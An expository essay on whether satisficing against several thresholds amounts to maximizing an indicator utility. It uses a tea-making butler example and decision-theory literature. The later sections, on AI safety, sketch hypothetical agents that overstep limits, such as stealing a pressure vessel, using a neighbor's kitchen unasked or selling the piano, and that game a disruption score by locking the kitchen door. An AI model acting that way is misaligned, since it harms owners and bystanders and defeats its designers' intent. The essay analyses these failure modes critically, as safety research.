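# Whether meeting several thresholds at once is the same as maximizing a single utility

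## Thresholds on several criteria, and what a single utility number would have to do

Decision theory studies how agents, such as people, firms, animals or computer programs, choose among options or ought to choose. The standard model is the maximizer, which searches for the option with the highest value of a given function. That function is usually a scalar utility, which gives each outcome a single number, so any two outcomes compare as better, worse or equal. A satisficer accepts an option once it is good enough, and does not need to know whether a better one exists. The word comes from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon.

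An agent often needs an option to be good enough in several respects at once. According to a standard argument, such an agent is maximizing a single utility, which is 1 for every outcome that meets all the thresholds and 0 for every other outcome, even though it doesn't seem to be trying to make any single quantity large. How much this argument proves depends on what it means for a set of thresholds to be "the same as" a utility number.

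### A cup of tea with three thresholds

*SatisfIA*, the outline of a research project led by Jobst Heitzig on AI agents that do not maximize, describes an AI butler that must make 100–150 ml of tea at 70–80°C. It may take at most ten minutes and spend at most $1, and it must succeed with a probability of at least 95%. A simpler version requires only that the tea be at least 70°C, take at most ten minutes and cost at most $1. Suppose the butler has five plans and knows exactly what each will produce.

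| Plan | Temperature | Time | Cost | Thresholds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75°C | 8 min | $0.50 | none |
| B | 90°C | 3 min | $0.95 | none |
| C | 72°C | 9 min | $0.20 | none |
| D | 69°C | 5 min | $0.30 | temperature, by 1°C |
| E | 20°C | 40 min | $6.00 | all three |

Temperature, time and cost are the criteria, the measured aspects of an outcome. The level of a criterion that counts as good enough is its threshold, or aspiration level. Write the criteria as u₁, …, uₙ and the thresholds as a₁, …, aₙ. The satisfactory set S then contains every option x that meets them all:

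S = {x : u₁(x) ≥ a₁, u₂(x) ≥ a₂, …, uₙ(x) ≥ aₙ}.

Upper limits fit the same form after a change of sign. If u₂ is minus the number of minutes, "at most 10 minutes" becomes u₂ ≥ −10, and plan A passes because −8 is more than −10. The set S is also the intersection of three sets, each containing the plans that meet one threshold. Plans A, B and C meet the temperature threshold, while A, B, C and D meet both the time threshold and the cost threshold. Only A, B and C belong to all three sets.

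A conjunctive aspiration requires every criterion to meet its threshold, with no trade-off between them. The margin of a criterion is the distance by which it lies above its threshold. Plan D has comfortable margins of five minutes and 70 cents, but its margin on temperature is −1°C, which is enough to rule it out. If a weighted score instead gives a plan one point per degree and subtracts two points per minute and ten per dollar, D scores 56, against 54 for A and 52 for C. The one plan that narrowly fails then outranks two of the plans that pass.

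### Simon's satisfactory payoffs

Separate thresholds have been part of the theory of satisficing from its beginning. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected to the "economic man" of traditional theory, who can attach a definite payoff to every outcome, rank all payoffs consistently and, where outcomes are uncertain, assign them probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations when a choice is at all complex, and he looked for simpler rules that an organism with limited abilities could follow.

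One of Simon's simplifications was a payoff function with only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. His example was a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon anticipated the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, yet any sensible seller prefers $25,000. He answered that the seller may receive offers one at a time and have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, and so never choose between the two prices. Alternatively, the two-valued function may be a fair approximation to a finer one if extra money beyond the threshold adds little. The later argument against satisficing centers on this same 1-or-0 function, which Simon had used in his own paper to make choice easier.

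Simon then replaced the single payoff with a vector of payoffs V₁, V₂ and so on. A vector suits a group whose members want different things, or one person who compares two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige and has no common unit for them. A payoff is satisfactory when every component Vᵢ is at least its own level kᵢ, which is the conjunctive aspiration in different notation. Simon's rule is to find a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, then look for an action whose possible outcomes all lie in that set. The rule uses no probabilities, and Simon pointed out that it guarantees neither that a suitable action exists nor that there is only one. Aspiration levels that rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce would tend to fix both problems.

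*Satisficing*, a survey by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), traces the name "satisficing" to Simon's 1956 follow-up article, about an organism that stays alive despite very limited cognitive abilities. The organism needs a path through its environment along which it can meet all its needs, each at some specified level. Simon calls these needs "incommensurable" in a passage about the article from his autobiography, which Collins quotes in *Simon's Models of My Life*. An animal that needs both food and water can follow such a path without any rate of exchange between the two. A scalar utility has to put both on one scale, even if it only sorts every combination into "enough" and "not enough".

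### Outcomes, lotteries and policies

The results of the five tea plans are certain, unlike those of most real plans. An outcome is one complete result, such as tea at 75°C after 8 minutes for $0.50. Testing an outcome takes three comparisons, and this one passes because 75 ≥ 70, 8 ≤ 10 and 0.50 ≤ 1.

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Suppose the butler's kettle works four times in five. Switching it on gives a 0.8 probability of the outcome just described and a 0.2 probability of a cup at 20°C for the same time and money. The joint success probability, or the probability that the tea meets all the thresholds at once, is 0.8.

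A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation the agent may face. One policy is to try the kettle and, if it fails, use the microwave. Suppose that when the kettle fails, the microwave works half the time, giving 72°C after 9 minutes for $0.60, and otherwise leaves the tea at 20°C. The policy succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. If the kettle's hot cup has utility 10, the microwave's hot cup 8 and a cold cup 0, the policy has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.8. The kettle alone has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so an agent that maximizes expected utility with these numbers adopts the policy.

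### Three meanings of "reduces to a utility"

The claim that the goal of meeting several thresholds at once reduces to a single utility number can mean three things, and an argument for one does not necessarily establish the others.

It can mean that the same options are acceptable. Then some function must have its highest value on exactly the options in S, the satisfactory set. For the tea, it must give A, B and C the same top value and D and E lower values. The indicator utility, which is 1 on S and 0 everywhere else, does this by construction.

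It can also mean that the satisficer and the maximizer choose the same option. The indicator utility alone can't guarantee this, because it leaves A, B and C tied. Simon suggested that an agent which examines options one after another takes the first satisfactory one. A butler that looks at D, then C, then A will make the tea by plan C. If it starts with E and goes on to B, it will use plan B. A utility that ranks C highest predicts the first choice but not the second, and no fixed ranking of the five outcomes predicts both. Simon admitted this difficulty for chess. A player who finds a forced mate plays it without checking whether another exists, so it is hard to predict which mate the player will choose without a theory of the order in which players examine moves. The difficulty disappears for someone selling a house, because the buyers arrive in a definite order.

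The most demanding reading is that both agents run the same procedure. In a later essay, Simon called behavior substantively rational when it is appropriate to given goals under given conditions, so the agent's goals are the only thing about it that matters. Procedural rationality concerns how the agent reaches its decision. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) similarly separated theories of how to decide from theories of what to decide.

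Two house sellers can make the same choices by different procedures. In the appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for each day. It equals the price the seller can expect on average by refusing today and setting all later acceptance prices optimally. In a two-day case, suppose the seller must accept whatever comes tomorrow, and the offer is equally likely to be $14,000 or $18,000. Waiting brings $16,000 on average, so the best acceptance price today is $16,000. A neighbor who has settled on $16,000 out of habit will accept and refuse the same offers today. The first seller is maximizing expected value and needs the probability distribution of tomorrow's offers to do it, while the neighbor needs only the $16,000 figure. Simon expected a seller who didn't know the distribution to start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust gradually.

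Searching for a satisfactory option can take far less computation than searching for the best one. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game chess position, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he searched two such positions for a clearly winning line, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

Artinger and colleagues describe a study of online used-car sales that found a similar gap in a real market. A standard economic equilibrium model fitted the average price and the spread of prices well, but it did not describe what the dealers were doing. Nearly all of them started with a high price and lowered it at fixed intervals until the car sold, which is why two almost identical cars on the same lot could have different prices. Good predictions of the overall pattern are therefore weak evidence about the procedure behind it.

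The procedures can also be the same. A programmer could write a maximizer of the indicator utility that stops at the first option with value 1, since no higher value exists, and its steps would match the satisficer's. A list of the options two agents accept is not enough to show whether they share a procedure; one has to examine how they work internally.

### Numbers for outcomes or numbers for lotteries

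"Utility" also has two possible meanings when results are uncertain. It can be a number assigned to each outcome, in which case the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. Or it can be a number assigned directly to each lottery, with no averaging.

The 95% requirement in Heitzig's original example belongs to whole lotteries. A function that expresses it gives 1 to every lottery with a joint success probability of at least 0.95 and 0 to the rest. Both the kettle alone, at 0.8, and the kettle with the microwave in reserve, at 0.9, get 0. The indicator utility on outcomes gives them expected utilities of 0.8 and 0.9, so a maximizer of it prefers the policy with the microwave. (Simon's rule of 1955 is stricter than either and rejects both, because each can end in a cold cup.)

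An aspiration can also be about an average. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, an introduction to the same line of research as Heitzig's butler, begins with agents whose goal is to make the expected value of some variable equal to a target. If the butler had to make the expected temperature at least 70°C, the policy with the microwave would fail even though nine cups in ten would meet every threshold, because the expected temperature would be 0.8 × 75 + 0.1 × 72 + 0.1 × 20 = 69.2°C.

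For any set of lotteries an agent accepts, some scalar function on lotteries assigns 1 to those lotteries and 0 to the others, so we learn almost nothing about the agent from the existence of such a function. The claim that the agent has a utility function on outcomes is much stronger, because the value of every lottery must then be the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, and the agent's attitudes to risk have to fit those values.

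### Why anyone hoped for a difference

Simon wanted a realistic account of human choice. The recent interest in whether meeting thresholds is really a form of maximization comes largely from AI safety research, where satisficers are attractive because they might not go to extremes as maximizers do. A butler that maximizes the temperature of tea has a reason to keep heating it, and to buy a pressure vessel once the water boils, while a butler with a threshold of 70°C has no such reason when the tea is at 75°C.

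On a larger scale, SatisfIA would ask a climate-managing system to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without decreasing global GDP, rather than to maximize some complicated function of temperature and GDP. The team worries that any such function will capture human wishes imperfectly, and that a powerful maximizer will push it to the point where the imperfections matter. They use "satisficing" only for an agent that has a more-is-better function and stops short of the maximum, not for their own target ranges, although Simon's usage covers both.

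*Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 forum post, first describes the appeal of satisficing. A maximizer tries to get as much utility as it can out of the universe. A satisficer that values each paperclip equally and has a target of 9 is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten, since the expected number is then 0.9 × 10 = 9. It does not go on to make more, as an agent with unbounded utility would, or obsessively recount the ones it has, as an agent with bounded utility would. But the same passage also equates a satisficer with a maximizer whose utility function is bounded, which is the kind of agent that would keep recounting its paperclips.

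## The indicator-function argument and what it proves

If the butler knows exactly what each plan will produce, it needs no probabilities, and the argument that it maximizes a single utility has four steps.

1. Each criterion gets an indicator of its own. Iᵢ(x) is 1 if uᵢ(x) ≥ aᵢ, and 0 if not.
2. The product of these indicators is I(x) = I₁(x) × I₂(x) × … × Iₙ(x). A product of ones and zeros is 1 only if every factor is 1, so I(x) = 1 exactly when x meets every threshold. This makes I the indicator utility of the satisfactory set S.
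3. Suppose that at least one available option is in S. Then the highest value of I among the available options is 1, and the options with that value are exactly the satisfactory ones.
4. A maximizer of I therefore chooses a satisfactory option, just as the satisficer does. So the satisficer is maximizing I.

Plan D, the tea at 69°C, has an indicator of 0 for temperature, 1 for time and 1 for cost, so its product is 0 × 1 × 1 = 0. One missed threshold makes the product 0, no matter how easily the plan meets the others. The weighted score that put D ahead of A and C is a sum, so good results on time and cost can make up for a missed temperature threshold.

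Some people conclude that, in decision theory, the difference between optimizing and satisficing is largely stylistic. They think either word will do, though the choice may matter in some applications, and that the real question is which quantities to optimize and which merely to keep acceptable. Jan Odhnoff, writing about business economics in 1965, saw room for both kinds of model. He complained that people often used the two words to grade the quality of a choice, although an optimal result in one model can be unsatisfactory in another. He advised against using either word in a general way.

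Steps 1 and 2 are pure arithmetic. Step 3 relies on an assumption that can fail, and step 4 depends on what "maximizing" means. The proof also assumes that the thresholds stay fixed when the available options change.

### When nothing is good enough

Suppose plans A, B and C are unavailable and the butler must choose between D and E. I is 0 for both, which is the highest value available, so a butler who maximizes I may choose either. He has no reason to prefer tea that is one degree too cool to a cold cup that takes 40 minutes and costs $6. Either choice is optimal by I but unsatisfactory by the thresholds, which is the possibility Odhnoff considered obvious.

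When no option passes, the thresholds alone don't tell a satisficer what to do either. Simon suggested lowering them when good options are scarce. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) imagine an employer with a cruder rule, who interviews candidates in alphabetical order, hires the first who is good enough and, if nobody is, hires the last one interviewed. Most people in the butler's place would probably serve D because it comes closest to passing. These agents could all agree on which options are satisfactory, yet a utility that correctly describes what one of them chooses when nothing passes may be wrong about another.

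An agent that knows nothing about its options in advance must examine all of them to discover that S is out of reach, so in this case it saves no effort compared with a maximizer. Lower thresholds make failure rarer, but it is hard to know how high a threshold can safely be set without first finding out how good the best options are, which is the search a satisficer hopes to avoid.

### Other functions with the same best options

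A designer who wants the butler to prefer D to E can replace I with a function that takes near misses into account. Comparing a miss in degrees with a miss in dollars requires common units, so let 10°C, 10 minutes and $1 each count as one unit. D's margins are then −0.1 for temperature, +0.5 for time and +0.7 for cost. Call the amount by which a criterion misses its threshold its shortfall, which is zero if the criterion passes. Here are four candidates:

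- the number of thresholds met;
- the smallest margin, capped at zero, so that a plan scores 0 if it passes everywhere and otherwise scores its worst miss;
- minus the total shortfall;
- the capped sum, which adds up the criteria after cutting each one off at its threshold.

The table adds three more plans, F, G and H, all of which fail.

| Plan | Result | I | Thresholds met | Smallest margin, capped | Minus total shortfall | Capped sum |
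|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75°C, 8 min, $0.50 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 90°C, 3 min, $0.95 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 72°C, 9 min, $0.20 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 69°C, 5 min, $0.30 | 0 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 4.9 |
| E | 20°C, 40 min, $6.00 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −13 | −8 |
| F | 62°C, 6 min, $0.40 | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 4.2 |
| G | 66°C, 14 min, $1.40 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −1.2 | 3.8 |
| H | 74°C, 16 min, $1.10 | 0 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.7 | 4.3 |

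In every column, A, B and C share the highest value, and no other plan reaches it. So the proof would also work with any of these functions in place of I.

It is easy to say exactly which functions would do. Call the set of options available on one occasion a menu. A function has the satisfactory options as its maximizers, on every menu that contains one, if and only if it has the same value throughout S and a lower value everywhere else. Such a function clearly works. To see that no other does, consider menus of two options. If both are satisfactory, both must be maximizers, so their values are equal. If only one is satisfactory, its value must be higher. Neither requirement says anything about how two unsatisfactory options compare, so a designer can rank them in any way at all. (The cap on the smallest margin is essential. Without it A would score 0.2, C 0.1 and B 0.05, and the function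 would prefer A for a reason that isn't in the thresholds.)

The last two columns rank every pair of plans the same way. Capping a criterion at its threshold gives the threshold minus the shortfall, so the capped sum always equals the sum of the thresholds, here 7 − 1 − 1 = 5, minus the total shortfall.

The other columns rank the plans differently when no plan passes. If A, B and C are unavailable, D has the best smallest margin and the least total shortfall, but it only ties with F on the number of thresholds met, even though F's tea is seven degrees colder. If D is unavailable too, an agent that maximizes the number of thresholds met serves F, one that minimizes the worst miss serves G, and one that minimizes the total shortfall serves H. An agent that maximizes I may serve any of the four remaining plans, including E.

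The result also depends on the units. If 20°C counts as one unit instead of 10°C, F's shortfall halves to 0.4 and F overtakes H, whose shortfall stays at 0.7. The choice of unit doesn't affect S, because rescaling a margin cannot change its sign. An agent that only needs to know whether each threshold is met doesn't need an exchange rate between degrees and dollars, but an agent that ranks near misses by their total size or looks for the worst miss does.

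Counting how many thresholds an option meets avoids the problem of units but assumes that the attributes are equal and exchangeable. Artinger and colleagues discuss a heuristic called tallying, which accepts an option if it meets at least k of the n thresholds. They class it as compensatory because it makes this assumption. If k = n, tallying is the same as the conjunctive aspiration. If k = 2, the butler would accept D and F even when A was available.

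The thresholds determine only which options rank highest when at least one option meets them all. Whoever writes the utility function chooses the rest of it, so more than one function fits the same thresholds.

### Whether any agent fails to maximize

Step 4 moves from "chooses an option where I is highest" to "maximizes I". If maximizing means only that, every agent maximizes some function. Define f as 1 if an agent acts as it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Even a butler that throws the cup at the wall maximizes its f. A constant function is even simpler, since every option maximizes it.

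Osborne and Rubinstein define rational choice so that a constant function cannot explain every choice. A choice function picks one option from every possible menu. They call it rationalizable only if some preference relation makes the chosen option the unique best on every menu. If the chosen option only had to be one of the best, they point out, indifference between all options would rationalize any choice function. With three options there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 choice functions, because the agent has three ways to choose from the full menu and two ways to choose from each pair. Under the stricter definition, only six of them are rationalizable, one for each strict ranking of the options. An agent's choice function is not among the six if it picks a over b, b over c and c over a.

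The indicator utility does not meet this stricter standard, because it has ties whenever two available plans are satisfactory and whenever none is. It is still much more informative than f. Anyone who knows the three thresholds can write it down before the butler acts, and can predict that the butler will never serve D when A is available. Writing down f first requires a complete account of the butler's behavior, and one can then predict nothing from f that the account didn't already contain. The triviality objection therefore does not refute the proof, but it does undermine the further inference that an agent that maximizes some function will behave like the maximizers people worry about.

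Heitzig's project on non-maximizing agents avoids the problem by defining a maximizer by its algorithm. A maximizer takes an objective function as input, runs an optimization algorithm to find, at least approximately, the action with the highest predicted expected value, and outputs that action. The team considers the optimization step crucial because without it every agent would count as a maximizer. Whatever an agent does, one can afterwards find a function that the action maximizes.

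Under this definition, a butler that checks each plan against three limits is not a maximizer, but one that passes I to a general-purpose optimizer is, even if both serve plan C. The difference matters if a programmer makes a mistake, such as giving the second butler the temperature instead of I. The optimizer will then look for the hottest tea it can find. The first butler takes no objective function, so the worst a programmer can do is give it the wrong limits, which can do harm but won't make it search for extremes.

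The definition does not always clearly separate maximizers from satisficers. A maximizer of the indicator that stops at the first 1 takes the same steps as a satisficer, and for a program this simple, it hardly matters which term we use.

Another way to distinguish satisficing from maximizing is by the agent's aim. Metapsychology's *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a review of a book on the subject, discusses Kate, a shopper who buys the first satisfactory toothpaste she finds. In one sense she fails to maximize, because she isn't trying to find the best toothpaste. But if she stops early to save time and energy for more worthwhile activities, stopping is part of an optimizing strategy. According to the review, Kate satisfices only if she aims at a satisfactory toothpaste rather than the best one given her limited time.

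These aims can lead to different behavior. If Kate is a satisficer with demanding standards and nothing in the first shop meets them, she may have to go to another shop, and may end up spending more time than an optimizer would. A shopper trying to save time would be more likely to buy the best tube on the shelf and leave. The function that this shopper maximizes is also quite different from I, since it includes the time spent searching.

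### Consistent choices under fixed thresholds

Many economists would consider this irrelevant. Osborne and Rubinstein explain that the standard justification for modeling people as rational is that their behavior can often be described as if they chose the best option, even though they rarely do so consciously. On this view, it matters only whether a satisficer's choices are as consistent as a maximizer's.

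Property α is a basic test of consistency. If an agent chooses an option from a menu, it must choose the same option from any smaller menu drawn from the first that still contains it. Every rationalizable choice function passes this test, and when the number of options is finite, every choice function that passes is rationalizable. The ranking that rationalizes it puts the agent's choice from the full set first, its choice from the remaining options second, and so on.

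The employer with the alphabetical list passes. Osborne and Rubinstein's proof puts the satisfactory candidates at the top of the ranking in the order of the interviews, and the unsatisfactory ones below them in the reverse order. A butler that examines the original five plans alphabetically, by the same rule, has the ranking

A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ E ≻ D,

where ≻ means "is preferred to". This ranking correctly predicts the butler's choice from every menu, and the chosen plan is always the unique best. It also places cold tea that takes 40 minutes and costs $6 above tea that is one degree too cool. The butler has no such taste. E ranks above D only because E comes later in the alphabet and the rule is to take the last plan if none is satisfactory. A utility can reproduce an agent's choices perfectly and be a very poor guide to what the agent is trying to do.

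The ranking works only if the order of examination stays the same. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, allow for changing orders by having the agent choose from a list rather than a menu. Their main condition is that an agent can split a list in two, choose from each part and then choose between the two winners without changing the final result. This is equivalent to requiring that removing an option the agent didn't choose doesn't change the choice.

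Rubinstein and Salant prove that an agent satisfies the condition exactly when it maximizes a preference relation, with ties allowed, and breaks each tie by position on the list. For each group of equally good options, it must either always take the first or always take the last. The satisficer has two such groups, the satisfactory options and the unsatisfactory ones. It takes the first satisfactory option or, if there are none, the last unsatisfactory one.

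This is the indicator argument stated more carefully, with the tie-breaking rule separate from the utility. Rubinstein and Salant also show that only one preference relation fits any given agent of this kind. For a satisficer that takes the last option when none is satisfactory, that relation is the two-level ranking represented by the indicator function I. The total shortfall and the other functions in the table would be wrong for this agent because it ignores how narrowly a plan fails. An agent that looks for the plan that fails most narrowly has a different ranking, with many levels below S.

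Suppose an observer sees the menus but not the order in which the agent examines the options. The observer can collect every option that the agent would choose from a menu under some order. For the butler, these are A, B and C when all five original plans are available, and D and E when only those two are. Rubinstein and Salant show that choices collected in this way satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. The axiom applies to any two menus that both contain options X and Y. If the agent may choose X from the first menu and Y from the second, then it may also choose X from the second. This is easy to believe when the thresholds are fixed, because whether A passes depends on its temperature, time and cost, and not on what else the butler could have made.

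### Thresholds that move with the menu

Simon expected aspiration levels to rise and fall with the options, which can make an agent's choices inconsistent. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, studies an agent that accepts every option whose utility reaches a threshold, which can differ between menus.

In his example, the options w, x, y and z have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. When all four are available, the threshold is 1, so x, y and z are acceptable. Removing w raises the threshold to 3, so only z is acceptable. The agent is then no longer willing to take x, even though it would never have taken the option that was removed.

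No fixed utility is maximized by exactly the acceptable options on both menus, because x, y and z would need equal values on the larger menu and z would need a higher value than x on the smaller one. In Tyson's terms, the agent violates contraction consistency, which requires an acceptable option to remain acceptable on any smaller menu that still contains it. Contraction consistency is one half of the weak axiom, and the other half is strong expansion, which requires that if any option acceptable on a small menu is still acceptable after the menu grows, every option acceptable on the small menu is too.

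Tyson's explanation is that large menus are confusing. The agent prefers z to x but fails to notice this when there are four options. Tyson assumes that an agent who notices a preference on a large menu will also notice it on any smaller menu that contains both options, since removing options shouldn't make a problem harder. Under this assumption, the agent can become more discriminating as the menu shrinks.

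His framework also allows the reverse reduction. If the threshold on each menu equals the highest utility available there, the agent accepts only the best options, so maximizing is a special case of satisficing with a threshold that varies by menu. The indicator argument makes fixed-threshold satisficing a special case of maximizing, but neither reduction shows which description is more fundamental.

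Tyson's agent still has a single underlying ranking, and only the cutoff changes. He proves that, for a finite set of options, a description of this kind with a different utility for each option exists exactly when a certain relation has no cycles. The relation holds between x and y if the agent accepts x and rejects y from some menu.

An agent with several thresholds can break even this condition. Suppose the butler raises its minimum temperature to 74°C whenever every available plan is at least 72°C, and cuts its cost limit to $0.40 whenever every plan costs $0.50 or less. If the menu is A, B and C, the minimum temperature goes up, so the butler accepts A at 75°C and rejects C at 72°C. If the menu is A, C and D, the cost limit comes down, so it accepts C at $0.20 and rejects A at $0.50. No single ranking of the plans can produce both results, even if the cutoff differs between menus. This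 could not happen with one criterion, because moving its threshold never changes the order of the options.

A utility can still fit the choices if the options are described more finely. Osborne and Rubinstein retell an example by Luce and Raiffa about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon when the choice is salmon or steak. The waiter returns to say that snails and frog's legs are also available. The diner hates both, but changes the order to steak. No preference relation over the four dishes fits these choices. But a kitchen that serves snails is probably a good one, so the diner now expects better steak. If "high-quality steak" and "low-quality steak" are separate options, the choices are consistent.

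Counting the same option on different menus as different outcomes makes sense in the restaurant, because the longer menu contains information about the steak. But the butler's plan A produces the same cup of tea whether the alternative is B or D. A theorist could still count "A when B is available" and "A when D is available" as different outcomes and find a utility that fits. This method can fit any behavior, so the resulting utility would be no more informative than f.

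### Predicting choices and describing processes

Artinger and colleagues trace the disagreement over as-if descriptions to Milton Friedman and Simon. Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory's assumptions are never realistic, and that economists should ask whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose. Simon wanted models of the decision process as well.

For a butler with fixed thresholds and at least one satisfactory plan, Friedman's position is quite reasonable. The indicator function I predicts which plans are acceptable, and someone who only wants drinkable tea may not need to know more. But Artinger and colleagues point out that to establish whether a person has an aspiration level, researchers also need to find out what information the person inspects, when they stop searching and how they then decide.

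They describe two experiments that did this. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) paid participants to find valuable options, whose values they had to work out from positive and negative numbers, and recorded which option each participant preferred at every moment. Participants moved from lower-valued to higher-valued options and stopped after finding one above their aspiration level. Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe (2012) used an eye tracker to follow people choosing between familiar brands of instant noodles. A model with a separate threshold for each attribute predicted the data much more closely than a model based on expected utility. After finding a brand that met all their thresholds, people looked up some more information to verify it and then stopped searching.

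The noodle experiment comes close to being an example of a conjunctive aspiration, and it is good evidence that people sometimes use one. It counts against the particular utility model that the researchers tested, and it supplies facts about the search that the indicator function I does not specify. It does not refute the indicator argument, because someone maximizing I would accept the same noodles.

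Sometimes choices do provide evidence of the process behind them. In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2022) developed a satisficing model in which people misjudge the values of options, and more complex options lead to errors. Some of its predictions about how complexity affects the probability of a choice differ qualitatively from those of maximization models. They tested the predictions on hundreds of millions of chess moves by highly experienced players, found that the data confirmed the satisficing model, and concluded that they could reject maximization. This result rules out a class of models with definite predictions, but no data could rule out the claim that the players maximized some function or other, because that claim makes no predictions.

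There is also a theoretical reason to expect such traces. Salant represents a decision-maker as an automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of internal states as it processes information, and measures the complexity of a choice rule by the smallest number of states that can carry it out. He proves that any rule simpler than utility maximization displays framing effects, so presenting the same options differently can change the choice. He also finds that the rules that best balance high utility and low complexity are satisficing procedures that depend on what the agent has already seen and favor options near the beginning or end of a list.

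## Choosing among options that all meet the thresholds

The indicator utility I is 1 for plans A, B and C, so we can predict from it that the butler will serve one of them, but not which one. Every agent that acts has some tie-breaking rule for choosing among satisfactory options, even if nobody designed it. The rule hardly matters when the options are three ordinary ways of making tea, but it matters much more when an agent can find thousands of satisfactory plans, some of them bizarre.

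### Behavior that the thresholds leave undefined

Stuart Armstrong wrote a post about satisficers and paperclips in 2011 and returned to the subject in March 2015. LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, lists both posts in its *Satisficer* index. By 2015 Armstrong thought the real problem with satisficers was that their behavior is undefined, rather than that they "want" to become maximizers. People picture an agent that does the minimum required to reach its goal, without specifying what "minimum required" means.

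Armstrong's example is an agent that needs an expected utility of at least 0.5. Within a minute it can press a button that makes one paperclip, which is enough. It could also send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. It could write a giant work of Harry Potter fan fiction, force people on Reddit to think up creative ways of pressing the button, and use the best one. It could rewrite itself as a maximizer, or as a program that only presses buttons. All of these plans meet the threshold. Armstrong concluded that if designers want a satisficer to have a low impact, they have to build that in deliberately.

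The agent neither gains nor loses anything from the cream cheese, so it has no reason either to bother with it or to avoid it. A person with a sufficient plan usually stops there, because effort is unpleasant and they have better things to do. An agent whose only goal is to reach 0.5 has no such reason to stop unless someone adds one. Although the choice is "undefined", a program will still make one, and the order of its search, a random number or some detail of the code will determine which.

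### Tie-breaking rules for the tea

A new plan, J, helps show how the rules differ. The butler goes into the neighbor's kitchen without asking and makes the tea in the neighbor's pressure cooker. The tea reaches 120°C in 7 minutes and costs $0.40, so J meets all three thresholds of the simpler version of the task. Suppose the butler can also measure disruption by counting the objects it leaves out of place in its owner's kitchen: two for A, five for B, three for C and none for J.

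| Tie-breaking rule | Choice from A, B and C | Choice once J is available |
|---|---|---|
| First found, in alphabetical order | A | A |
| Uniformly random | each with probability 1/3 | each with probability 1/4 |
| Cheapest | C | C |
| Least disruptive | A | J |
| Hottest | B | J |

Taking the first satisfactory plan can involve less optimization than any other rule, but that depends on the order in which the agent considers plans. If the butler starts with the ways the household normally makes tea, it will stop before it considers J. If it goes from the cheapest plan to the most expensive, it will always serve the cheapest satisfactory one, and if it starts with the hottest, it will serve J. An agent that accepts the first good candidate proposed by a powerful optimizer is therefore not necessarily mild.

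### Pushing one favored criterion

The butler that breaks ties by temperature prefers plan x to plan y if I(x) > I(y), or if I(x) = I(y) and x is hotter. Such an ordering is lexicographic. It works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Whenever at least one plan is satisfactory, the butler is solving this problem:

maximize temperature(x), subject to time(x) ≤ 10 minutes and cost(x) ≤ $1.

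The butler now maximizes temperature, with the limits on time and cost as constraints. The 70°C threshold no longer affects the choice, because if any plan meets all three thresholds, the hottest plan within the time and cost limits must be at least 70°C.

A single utility can also describe it. For temperatures from 0 to 999°C, let

U(x) = I(x) + temperature(x)/1000.

With this function, A scores 1.075, B 1.090, C 1.072 and J 1.120, while D scores only 0.069. The second term is always less than 1, so extra heat cannot make up for a missed threshold. This function is far more worrying than the function I, although the same plans count as satisfactory under both.

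The remaining constraints still limit the butler, which can't buy a pressure vessel for $50. But it can steal one, since theft doesn't appear in the budget, and the harder it pushes the temperature, the more such gaps it will find. An upper limit of 80°C, as in Heitzig's original example, would rule out both B and J. The hottest-first butler would then serve A. It would still have a reason to get from 75°C to 80°C if it could, and the limit wouldn't stop it from harming things nobody thought to measure along the way.

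Choosing the cheapest option has the same structure, with negative cost as the favored criterion. In the table, the result is no worse than a cup at 72°C, because C happens to be both cheap and ordinary. If cost means money spent, it can't go below zero, so a butler that has found free tea has no reason to economize further. If cost means spending minus income, the butler can lower it further by selling household items such as the piano.

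### Least disruption is also an objective

Armstrong seems to have asked for a rule that picks the least disruptive satisfactory plan. This rule is also a lexicographic maximizer, since among satisfactory plans it maximizes the negative of the disruption score. In the table it picks J, which takes place in the neighbor's kitchen and scores zero because the score counts only objects in the owner's kitchen.

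Minimizing disruption still differs from maximizing heat in an important way, because disruption can't go below zero. If the score is accurate, the best possible plan makes the tea and changes nothing else, and an agent that finds this plan can't improve the score any further. Optimizing is then harmless, and even desirable. It is also fairly harmless when there are only a few plans and somebody has checked each one, because using a poor score to choose among A, B and C can do little damage.

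Problems arise when the agent can search widely and the score leaves something out or uses the wrong comparison. Suppose the butler compares the kitchen at noon with the kitchen that morning. Its owner normally makes a sandwich at eleven and leaves the bread out, so the butler can improve its score by locking the kitchen door. Comparing with what would have happened without the butler removes this incentive, but whoever writes the score must then specify that outcome and decide whether a pleasant surprise for the owner counts as a disruption.

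One could instead set a limit on disruption, say three misplaced objects. This takes B off the list, and leaves A, C and J tied. A designer can keep adding thresholds in this way, and each one may remove some bad plans, but whenever two plans survive, something else must choose between them. If that something is a ranking, the agent optimizes the ranking. (Heitzig's group builds safety criteria into this step of its algorithm.)

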